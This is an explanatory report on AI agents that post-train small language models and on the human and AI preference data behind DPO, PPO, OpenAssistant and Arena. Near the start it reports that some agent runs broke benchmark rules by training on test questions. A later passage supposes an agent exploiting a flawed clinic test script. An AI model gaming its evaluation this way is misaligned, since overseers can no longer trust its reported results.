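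Agents did best on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on function calling. Google's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 67 percent, but Google had to train it for many other tasks too. Some runs broke the rules, for example by training on test questions, and Rank and colleagues gave them the score the model had before the agent trained it.

Rank and colleagues put the charges for using Opus 4.6 at $600 to $750 a run, which must mean all 28 jobs, because the Python job in the log cost only $4.62. Renting the GPU for all 28 jobs adds up to $840, so each trained model cost at most about $57. That is about what the clinic's nurse earns in an hour and a quarter at the wage assumed earlier.

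### Why the agents kept to imitation

Every agent relied mainly on SFT, usually through TRL or Hugging Face's more general training software. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 added GRPO after SFT in a third of its jobs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3 percent. The reward was always an automatic check of the answer. Rank and colleagues found a single use of a preference-based method, when Sonnet 4.6 tried DPO on a creative-writing job.

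A lack of software or public comparisons does not explain this. TRL can start a DPO run with one command, and the agents could have downloaded UltraFeedback. By the estimates in the previous section, training a model of 4 billion weights with LoRA for one pass through UltraFeedback's comparisons would take about three and a half hours on an A100, and less on the H100 the agents had.

Starting with SFT was sensible. Zephyr did badly when its makers skipped that step, and most of the seven tests have answers that a program can check. But the agents seldom reconsidered their choice. They rewrote their scripts, in some cases up to ten times, but mainly changed the data and settings. *TrainExplorer* (2026) found that Claude Code changed its training objective or data source from one training run to the next 9.5 percent of the time. Teams of agents can have the same problem. In *Athanor* (2026),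 several agents working together all settled on the same body of training text.

*TrainExplorer* also presents a system of the same name that is meant to correct this habit. Its developers summarised more than 300 research papers in a library that the agent consults before it starts. The agent then changes one part of the process at a time so it can tell which change helped. With this system, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 raised its average from 31.7 to 39.0 percent and changed strategy in 37.5 percent of cases. In a test on the smallest base model, removing the planning stage that uses the library lowered the average by 5.3 points. Ordinary agents can also find papers online, so they probably lacked the habit of looking for alternatives more than they lacked information.

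### How scores rose during 2026

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9 percent. In the version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the best agent reached 27.9 percent. In a November table in *TrainExplorer*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score of the general-purpose agents, at 36.2 percent.

The latest official scores come from version 1.2 of the benchmark, which uses six tests and leaves out function calling, so its averages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the leaderboard's results as of early November for one base model, Qwen3-4B. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 53.7 percent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 50.8 percent. The official assistant scored 61.2 percent.

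The individual tests allow a closer comparison. On all six, the base model's score is the same in both papers, and so is the official assistant's, which suggests that the scoring has not changed. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.4 was among the agents tested in March.

| Test | Base model | Trained by GPT-5.4 | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Fable 5.1 | Official assistant |
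|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 3.3 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 53.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 13.4 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| School arithmetic | 41.9 | 51.6 | 80.1 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| Python programming | 36.6 | 25.8 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| Health advice | 13.4 | 16.6 | 27.1 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Creative writing | 3.4 | 6.5 | 32.9 | 93.7 | 86.8 |
| Average with version 1.2's weights | 15.5 | 18.5 | 36.9 | 53.7 | 61.2 |

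GPT-5.4 made the model it was training worse at Python. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) read through the agents' work and found that GPT-5.4 ran many tiny experiments, such as LoRA on a few hundred examples. It also often left the base model's end-of-text setting unchanged, so the trained model kept writing after it had answered. This resembles the padding fault that Huang and colleagues warned about in 2024. Of GPT-5.4's training attempts, 19 percent brought any improvement, compared with 49 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer open-weight model.

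Models can learn part of this skill. Gao and colleagues built 281 practice tasks, recorded stronger models working on them, and kept 324 sessions in which the agent had worked well and the trained model had improved. SFT on these sessions raised the PostTrainBench average of an open-weight model with 35 billion weights from 13.1 to 30.0 percent, about level with the much larger GLM-5.2. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53.3 after training on sessions that met both criteria, but 26.1 when the researchers had selected sessions only by whether the trained model improved.

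Zheng and colleagues did something similar with GLM-5.3 and 350 records of complete training projects. They had a model judge each decision, and left the bad decisions out of the training loss while keeping them as context. GLM-5.3's average on version 1.2 rose from 36.6 to 48.2 percent. Training on the same records without this selection gave 45.6 percent.

### The creative-writing gap

Creative writing is the test closest to preference training because no program can check the answer. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, compares each piece by the trained model with one by the official assistant built from Qwen3-1.7B, and the score reflects how often the trained model's piece wins. The official assistant therefore scores 50 percent against itself.

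In March, the four official assistants averaged 70.2 percent on this test, and no agent scored above 10.2. Base models with a few examples in the prompt scored 7.2, so the agents' training had achieved very little. *TrainExplorer*'s November table lists Kimi K3 as the best general-purpose agent, at 36.7 percent, about half the official assistants' average.

The other tests give a reason to doubt that the gap exists because the makers had preference data and the agents did not. In March, Opus 4.6 closed 9 percent of the gap between the base models and the official assistants in creative writing, and only 12 percent in competition mathematics, where comparisons are unnecessary because a program can check every answer. Since then, writing has improved much faster. Fable 5.1's version of Qwen3-4B beats the official assistant at writing but has closed less than half the gap in competition mathematics.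 If a lack of comparisons had been the main obstacle, writing scores should have been the last to catch up.

The improvement seems to come mainly from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. The rules forbid submitting another model, but they allow an agent to download one to use as a teacher. According to Gao and colleagues, large gains in creative writing often depend on this. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used a larger teacher, and they averaged 9.6 and 12.9 percent in writing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher in ten of its 28 jobs, six of them in writing or health advice. Published logs show that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, used distillation only on those two tests. Gao and colleagues' own model remained weak at writing, which they attribute to the lack of distillation in its training records.

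Zheng and colleagues don't describe how Fable 5.1 trained its writing model, so it may have used a different method. But Fable 5 had already scored 85.7 percent with Qwen3-4B, almost the same as the official assistant. Claude Opus 5 scored 42.5 in Claude Code and 86.8 in Locus, which *Athanor* describes as a system for parallel searches lasting several days. A better search can apparently make up much of the difference without new human judgments.

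Preference data still matters, because a teacher model that writes well has usually had preference training itself. An agent that copies such a teacher benefits from comparisons that another developer collected, as Zephyr benefited from the judgments behind GPT-4. The agents were short of good answers to imitate, but once they thought of using a teacher, they could generate those answers with some GPU time.

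The benchmark's rules also made the writing task harder for the agents than it would be for many real users. The test script came with a key to OpenAI's paid service so that GPT-5-mini could judge the answers, but the instructions forbade agents to use the key for anything else. Zephyr's recipe depends on ratings from a commercial model, so an agent repeating it had to run a judge model on its own GPU or rate the answers itself. A user with a budget could pay for the ratings, if the provider's terms allowed it. Agents could also write their own training examples, as Opus 4.5 did for health advice.

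The high scores of late 2026 should also be read with caution. GPT-5-mini may have the usual biases of model judges, and a teacher model may share them. A score of 93.7 percent means that GPT-5-mini nearly always rated the trained model's writing above that of a small assistant, but people might rate it less highly. Another benchmark, RSI Arena, avoids this problem. According to *Athanor*, ten agents each train the same base model with 30 billion weights, and people's preferences decide the ranking.

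Each PostTrainBench model also had to perform only one kind of task. The official Qwen3-4B assistant writes stories, solves equations and answers health questions with the same weights. Fable 5.1 could train a separate model for each, and nobody tested the writing model on arithmetic. A team that wants a general assistant has to improve one skill without damaging another, as Amazon's researchers found with Rufus-Air.

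The agents also had an advantage that most users would lack. Rank and colleagues gave them the test script, which they could run as often as they liked during the ten hours, and *TrainExplorer* submits the version that scored highest. The clinic would have to write its own test script, and if that script rewarded every mention of a nurse, the agent could produce a model that referred everyone to a nurse.

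## Experiments that compare the effect of data with the effect of method

The agents in PostTrainBench chose their data and training method together, so researchers cannot tell from their scores which choice mattered more. To find out, they have to change one and hold the other fixed. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and found that changing the comparisons affected their models several times as much as changing the algorithm. Later studies mostly agree, but they also suggest that much of the benefit of good data comes from well-written answers, which a strong model can supply, rather than from the judgments of which answer is better.

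### PPO against DPO

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that AllenAI had built on Meta's Llama 2. They trained it with DPO on each of 14 public preference datasets separately and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8. Training on UltraFeedback gave the highest average, 61.0, and training on user votes from the website Chatbot Arena gave the lowest, 51.5. The Chatbot Arena model did worse than the starting model because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Larger datasets did not reliably give better results. Half a million pairs drawn from forum votes gave an average of 56.9, while the 9,270 pairs in HelpSteer, rated by human annotators, gave 58.0.

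For five of the datasets, the team also trained a reward model on the same comparisons and ran PPO. They cut the larger sets to 60,908 comparisons so that dataset size would not skew the results. Only the Arena set was smaller, with 20,465.

| Comparisons | Who judged them | Average after DPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Users | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | Forum voters | 56.7 | 57.3 |
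| HH-RLHF | Human labellers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | A language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Switching from the worst dataset to the best raised the score by 6.3 points with either algorithm. Without the Arena votes, the gap between the best and worst datasets was still 4.3 points with DPO and 4.9 with PPO. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback gave a higher score than training with PPO on any of the other four datasets.

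The averages hide differences between tasks. UltraFeedback raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, but no dataset changed factual knowledge by more than a point. PPO's advantage over DPO was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, partly because DPO made the model worse at coding on three of the five datasets and PPO did so on none. PPO was also ahead by 2.3 points in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of algorithm therefore matters more than the overall average suggests for a team that mainly wants to preserve its model's coding ability.

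In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, better reward models did little to improve the language models trained against them. Training a reward model on about 260,000 comparisons from six datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a test of picking the preferred answer, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the language model's average score fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion weights raised the average to 62.8, mostly through better school arithmetic.

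The prompts used in PPO had a large effect on one narrow task. With arithmetic questions as prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46 percent before preference training to 62 percent, without any new preference judgments. A broader mix with extra mathematics and coding prompts did not improve overall performance.

The measured effect of data depends on which datasets a study includes, since adding a worse one always makes data look more important. The choice of starting model can matter just as much. When Ivison and colleagues trained the newer Llama 3 8B on the same SFT data, it averaged 61.3 before any preference training. That is 4.5 points above the Llama 2 version, slightly more than the 4.2 points gained from DPO on the best comparison data.

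### Newer algorithms and fresher answers

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with four of them (IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO) on writing product reviews. None was consistently better than DPO, and some were noticeably worse.

A larger test gives more support to the view that the algorithm matters. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), models with 7 billion weights were 85.8 percent accurate with SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model), 83.9 percent with DPO, 80.2 percent with KTO and 76.4 percent with SFT alone. At 3 billion weights the order reversed, with SFT best at 18.4 percent and SimPO worst at 6.9 percent. A team that picked its algorithm in trials on a small model could therefore choose the wrong one for a larger model.

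Those results also show the effect of the model. DPO with LoRA reached 16.0 percent at the smaller size and 83.9 percent at the larger. The paper attributes the jump to scale, but 68 points is a large gain for little more than twice the weights. The smaller model may also have had trouble with something simpler, such as the expected answer format.

PPO's advantage over DPO may come partly from the algorithm and partly from training on newly generated answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates the two by running DPO on newly generated answers and varying how often the model that generates them is updated to the latest weights. When that model is updated after every training step, DPO is as fully online as PPO. According to the paper, even occasional rounds of newly generated answers often improve on ordinary DPO.

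### How good the preferred answer is

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the preferred answer mattered far more than how clearly it differed from the rejected one, even though DPO learns from the contrast between the two.

One experiment used an SFT model with 8 billion weights and a reward model that ranked five answers to each prompt. The SFT model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. After DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts with the best answer always preferred, the score was between 33.6 and 36.5, depending on which of the other four answers was rejected. When the worst answer was always rejected, improving the preferred answer raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

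Better preferred answers also tend to widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, so the team ran a further test to separate the two effects. Improving the preferred answers while keeping the gap about the same raised scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by using worse rejected answers, with the preferred answers unchanged, raised scores by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently from distributions π<sub>w</sub> and π<sub>l</sub>, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

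$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

An answer becomes more likely if it is more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π<sub>l</sub> and π<sub>ref</sub> cancel, and the ideal result is π<sub>w</sub>, a model that writes exactly like the preferred answers.

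If that is what DPO does, simple imitation should work almost as well, and in this experiment it did. Further SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO with the same preferred answers, and rejected ones generated during training, scored 37.6. Imitation is not always a safe substitute, since Tunstall and colleagues found that Zephyr's chat score fell after SFT on top-rated answers. Still, the result is consistent with PostTrainBench, where agents caught up in creative writing mainly by copying a stronger model.

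He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AIR*, using the same SFT model. They had a language model score answers from 0 to 9, then trained with DPO on different selections of answer pairs. Among pairs with similar score gaps, those whose preferred answer scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.4 points higher than those whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. But they also found that very wide gaps did harm, which conflicts with the small benefit that Pan and colleagues measured. Pairs with a score gap of two or three gave results 5.4 points higher, on average, than pairs with a gap of four or more.

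Their last experiment held the number of comparisons at 14,000. The SFT model averaged 34.0 across five sets of tests, and DPO on ordinary pairs raised this to 40.4. Better-chosen pairs raised it another 5.3 points, to 45.7. The largest single improvement, 1.8 points, came from asking the judge to score one answer at a time instead of two together. More detailed instructions for the judge made the results worse.

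Ivison and colleagues had earlier reached a contrary conclusion, that the judgments mattered more than the quality of the answers. They trained on three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with answers written by strong, middling and weak models, and the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues found their largest differences on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges the answers. On school arithmetic, better preferred answers raised scores by only 0.7 to 2.8 points.

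### The model's own answers and borrowed ones

Lambert's textbook recommends comparisons between answers from the model in training, and both 2025 studies tested how many are needed. He and colleagues got the best results by pairing one of the model's own answers with one from another model. This scored 1.4 points higher than using only answers from other models and 2.6 points higher than using only the model's own. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10 percent of the model's own answers, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor.

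Results also depend on which answer in each pair is the model's own. He and colleagues trained a model on a set in which every preferred answer came from another model and every rejected one from the model itself. It averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, below the SFT model's 16.9, while training on a balanced set with the same share of own answers gave an average of 29.4. The model could fit the first set by learning to recognise who wrote an answer, without learning anything about quality.

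This effect can be severe. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, so a phrase twice as common in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones becomes about 1,000 times more likely relative to a phrase equally common in both. Pan and colleagues also took their rejected answers from the model, but they avoided the problem by generating new ones during training. Once the model dropped a habit, the new rejected answers probably stopped showing it, and training penalized it less. Anyone who builds comparisons by pairing a stronger model's answers with their own model's should check for this problem, because the resulting file looks normal.

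### What curation involves

Djuhera and colleagues compared five public preference datasets under identical DPO settings. The best overall was the one AllenAI made for Tülu 3, with about 270,000 comparisons. It raised the average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0 for a Llama model and from 56.6 to 59.6 for a Qwen model. A dataset made only of coding comparisons was the best for coding, but it lowered the Llama model's score on a test of science questions by ten points.

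They then built a better set, UltraMix, from all five. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a preferred answer that a separate reward model also preferred, and a reasonably high score for that answer. They also removed duplicates, because the Tülu 3 set already contained many UltraFeedback examples. Training on the remaining 170,000 pairs raised the Llama average by just 0.2 points over the Tülu 3 set. Scores for coding, harder mathematics and instruction following fell, apparently because the filters had removed useful examples.

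The team put back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning, some with only average prompts. The final set of 190,000 scored 56.0 with Llama and 62.1 with Qwen, and it was the best set for all six other models they tried. It is hard to say which addition accounts for these results. In the paper's breakdown, the share of information-seeking prompts rises after the mathematics and coding pairs go in, although adding pairs of other kinds should have lowered it.

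Curators also have to remove test questions from the training data, or the test scores will be unreliable. Ivison and colleagues used Argilla's cleaned version of UltraFeedback, which excludes the TruthfulQA prompts that had leaked into Zephyr's data, so their large gain in truthfulness did not come from that leak.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with because nobody knows for certain which ones are wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tried 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, training Llama 3 8B with DPO each time. The most reliable method used a committee of six public reward models. If more than half scored the rejected answer higher, the researchers treated the pair as mislabelled and either removed it or swapped the two answers. The table shows how another reward model scored the trained models' answers.

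| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised this score on all four datasets. Swapping is riskier than removal because a mistaken swap trains the model towards the worse answer, while a mistaken removal only loses a good pair. Cleaning can also be worse than leaving the data alone. When GPT-4o was the only judge, removing the pairs whose labels didn't match its judgements lowered the HelpSteer2 score to 5.66.

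Reversing some preference labels helped on HH-RLHF, and *RLTHF* (2025) also reports this. Reversing a quarter of that dataset's labels raised the DPO model's win rate against its SFT starting point from 51.0 to 55.7 percent. On Reddit summaries, reversing a fifth of the labels added less than a point, which may be because HH-RLHF contains more errors.

To check for length bias, a curator can count the pairs in which the preferred answer is longer. If it is longer in 70 percent of pairs, a model can fit 70 percent of the data by learning to write longer answers. The curator can then add or remove pairs until length no longer predicts the label. Lambert's chapter describes length and formatting biases as easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Labellers often like being agreed with, and their instructions may not mention sycophancy.

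More elaborate selection does not always improve results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that actively picks which pairs to learn from during online DPO, and found random selection hard to outperform.

### Forty million comparisons

In the largest of these curation efforts, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Amazon's team and Yin and colleagues both used reward models downloaded from this work.

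The team labelled the data in two stages. The first covered about a million pairs, and people checked a small set of them under strict rules. The team trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and searched the unchecked data for similar ones. Language models labelled these, using prompts that included human judgments on similar pairs. The team repeated this cycle eight times. In the second stage, reward models and language models sorted the remaining millions of pairs without further human help. Pairs whose labels matched the best reward model's preference were accepted without further checks, and language models judged the rest.

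The resulting reward model, with 8 billion weights, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the improvement did not come from a new training method. Other groups had modified the loss of an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion weights, and none of their versions beat the original on average.

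In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the team's initial reward model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best. Adding some of the 14 million discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, raised the final average to 88.6.

The team also compared language models with people as curators, using only the first cycle. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. This is the best evidence in these studies that human judgment is still scarce and valuable. However, the language models dated from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

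The value of human labels also depended on the guidance and tools the annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the groups of pairs they labelled already differed by up to 0.6 points. A description of the task and of what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points. Adding search engines, AI assistants and a full set of rules raised it to 3.2. A team that pays for quick opinions may therefore gain little, even if the annotators are conscientious.

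These scores measure how well a reward model picks the better answer. Ivison and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their reward models improved greatly on such tests but the language models trained with them hardly changed.

### Comparisons that do not exist yet

All of these experiments use existing comparisons, which may make human data look worse than it is. Ivison and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings beat every human dataset they tried, but they could only try public ones. According to Lambert's chapter, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The large difference between quick and careful annotation in the Skywork test suggests that a well-run private collection could do much better than the public ones.

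The language models trained in these studies were also small, mostly between 1 and 13 billion weights, and only some of Ivison and colleagues' reward models reached 70 billion. A leading model may already write better answers than most of the preferred ones in a public dataset, in which case training it to copy those would make it worse.

Model judges may also have inflated these results, as they may have done with Zephyr. Djuhera and colleagues used a model judge to filter their data, Pan and colleagues used one to sort theirs, and Yeh and Li also used one to score the results. This is less of a problem for tests with checkable answers, and UltraMix improved scores on those. Qwen scored 82.7 percent on school arithmetic when trained on UltraMix, compared with 76.8 percent when trained on the Tülu 3 set.

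None of the studies reports how much the improvements cost. Generating new answers and filtering old ones takes mostly computing power, so a small team can copy much of what worked here by renting GPUs. That doesn't help the clinic, because filtering can't supply comparisons about nurse referrals that a dataset lacks. The nearest parallel to the clinic's case is a side experiment by Ivison and colleagues, who trained on just the 811 comparisons in UltraFeedback that used TruthfulQA questions and saw truthfulness fall from 56.6 to 55.7. A thousand judgments from the clinic's nurse might work better, since she would be judging answers for the clinic's own purpose, but these studies don't show how many it would need.

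## OpenAssistant and Arena: comparisons given by volunteers and users

The studies in the previous section used existing public comparisons. Companies seldom publish the comparisons they pay for, so many of the public human judgments come from unpaid contributors. OpenAssistant asked volunteers to help build a free alternative to ChatGPT. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets people use leading models for free and asks them to vote on the answers.

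### How OpenAssistant built a conversation

When ChatGPT came out, open-source developers knew from the InstructGPT paper roughly how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAssistant's leader, Yannic Kilcher, recalled in an interview that these developers lacked base models and, above all, human data (Super Data Science Podcast, *OpenAssistant*, 2023). His team worked with LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, and set up a website where anyone could write, review and rank messages.

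Volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation. In an example from OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, the opening question, "Why can't we divide by 0?", has two replies, and one of them leads to a follow-up about irrational numbers, so the conversation forms a tree.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how a conversation tree grew. Three volunteers checked the opening question for spam and suitability. Others wrote up to two replies as the assistant, three people reviewed each reply, and three ranked the replies. Somebody else then continued as the user. These numbers changed over time, but a visitor always did one small task, so the project lost little when people left.

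Rankers had instructions to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length. They were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct reply and above a wrong one. Because rankers often disagreed, the team merged their lists with ranked pairs, a voting method that Tideman published in 1987. Suppose two people rank three replies A, B, C and one person ranks them B, A, C. A and B each beat C by three votes to none, and A beats B by two to one. The method accepts the clearest results first, which puts C last, and then the narrower one, which puts A above B. If the results form a circle, the method skips the weakest one. A merged ranking of three replies yields three comparisons.

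OpenAssistant volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users whose messages had attracted the most complaints. The rules banned pasting in ChatGPT's answers, and the team deleted messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model", but it acknowledges that some copied text will have got through.

### What 13,500 volunteers produced

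The first OpenAssistant release, in April 2023, contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of their quality. More than 13,500 volunteers had completed 625,000 tasks. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 conversation trees were complete, and 52,159 consisted of a single prompt that nobody had answered. A question is quicker to write than a good answer, which can take research. Volunteers completed about 57 tasks for every finished tree, including the tasks spent on unfinished ones.

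The final release, in November 2023, had 13,854 finished trees with 135,174 messages. English accounted for 48 percent of these messages. Spanish accounted for 21 percent, thanks to publicity from well-known people in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community. Japanese had 788 messages and Arabic 80. Volunteers had written 1,635 messages in Korean, but only 24 belonged to finished trees.

In a survey with 270 responses, 89 percent of contributors were male and the median age was 26. The team advertised the survey on its Discord chat server, so the results may describe the most active contributors better than the rest. But the most active contributors matter most, because a small number of them supplied a large part of the data.

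Kilcher and colleagues trained several open models on the conversations. The chat rating in the table comes from a language model's judgments. The other columns show scores on a set of tests that OpenAI published and on Python programming.

| Model | Chat rating | OpenAI's tests | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA 30B after SFT | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
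| LLaMA 30B after RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Falcon 40B after SFT on the top-ranked conversations | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The Falcon model beat ChatGPT on the chat rating but did far worse on the other two tests, which is a reason to distrust the rating. RLHF improved LLaMA's chat rating but lowered its programming score. The gains were smaller and less consistent than those reported for InstructGPT, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the comparisons were partly responsible. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by people, so the reward model was trained on human writing but then used to score a model's output. OpenAI's labellers had ranked answers written by the model itself.

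Kilcher announced the end of the project in October 2023. Willison writes in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the team could no longer justify the work of running servers and moderating content. Interest had also faded, and about four-fifths of the finished trees dated from the first three months.

Kilcher regarded the data as the project's main success because training a model had become easy for anyone. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, and other teams soon adopted the dataset. The QLoRA team, for example, trained its Guanaco models on fewer than 10,000 of the conversations. It used the volunteers' rankings to select the top replies as examples to imitate, not as comparisons.

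### Votes in return for free answers

Arena has kept growing, probably because its visitors benefit from using it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence the vote.

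*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the total at more than 10 million in June 2026. Voters write only a prompt, often one they wanted to ask anyway, and the models write the responses.

To check the votes, Berkeley graduate students judged a sample of the same answers without knowing which models had written them. They looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with the voters in 73 to 83 percent of cases and with each other in 79 to 90 percent. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. GPT-4 agreed with the students in 76 to 81 percent of cases, so it was about as good a substitute for a careful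 judge as an ordinary voter.

Some visitors don't take voting seriously. To test a statistical check for unusual voting, the team picked 25 users who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves (such as "hi" a hundred times) and 25 ordinary users. On its stricter setting, the check flagged 13 users in the first group and one in the second.

Visitors accept terms that allow Arena to publish their conversations. It released 33,000 conversations with votes in 2023, later a set of about 100,000, and another 140,000 in July 2025. Together these cover less than 3 percent of the votes it has collected. The prompts have a Creative Commons licence that permits any use with credit. The answers in the first set have a non-commercial licence, and those in the later sets remain subject to the terms of the companies whose models produced them, which often forbid training competing models. Arena also published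 a log of 1.8 million votes, which researchers can use to rank models but not to train them, because it contains no prompts or answers.

### What a vote measures

Critics have often complained that voters reward style, especially long answers with headings, lists and bold type. Arena replied in August 2024 with a method called style control, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma d)$$

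Here ξ is a model's strength, *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ, estimated from the votes, is the influence of that difference. For length, *d* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 600 and 200 tokens give 0.5. If γ were 1 and the two models were equally strong, the longer of these answers would win 62 percent of the time. The formula attributes that advantage to style, so the models' strengths remain equal.

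Length had much more influence than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena made the corrected ranking its default in 2025. The correction may go too far, because the extra content in a longer answer sometimes makes it better. It also changes only the ranking, so anyone who trains on the published votes still gets the original preference for length and has to balance the data themselves.

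Other influences are harder to measure. Lambert mentions that people may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The same people became stricter over time, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote.

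When voters did choose a winner in 2024, however, the stronger model won as often at the end of the period as at the start. Old comparisons therefore stay valid longer than old ratings, which matters for methods that use ratings, such as KTO. A company that pools two years of thumbs-up clicks may be mixing two different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting for this by having people judge a few unchanged models throughout.

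### Who receives the votes

Arena's votes are most useful to the companies whose models appear on the site. A company that serves its own model there receives visitors' prompts and fresh comparisons that include its model's answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. Arena showed some companies' models more often and retired open models sooner.

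Some companies also tested unreleased versions privately. Singh and colleagues found 27 such versions from Meta in one month before the release of Llama 4. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates a model's rank, because the best score is partly luck. Testing many versions also brings the company more votes.

To estimate the data's value, the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. ArenaHard takes its prompts from Arena and uses a language model as the judge, so the result shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like questions. In Ivison and colleagues' broader tests, Arena votes did more harm than good. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena denied treating anyone unfairly and said every developer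 was welcome to submit more models for testing.

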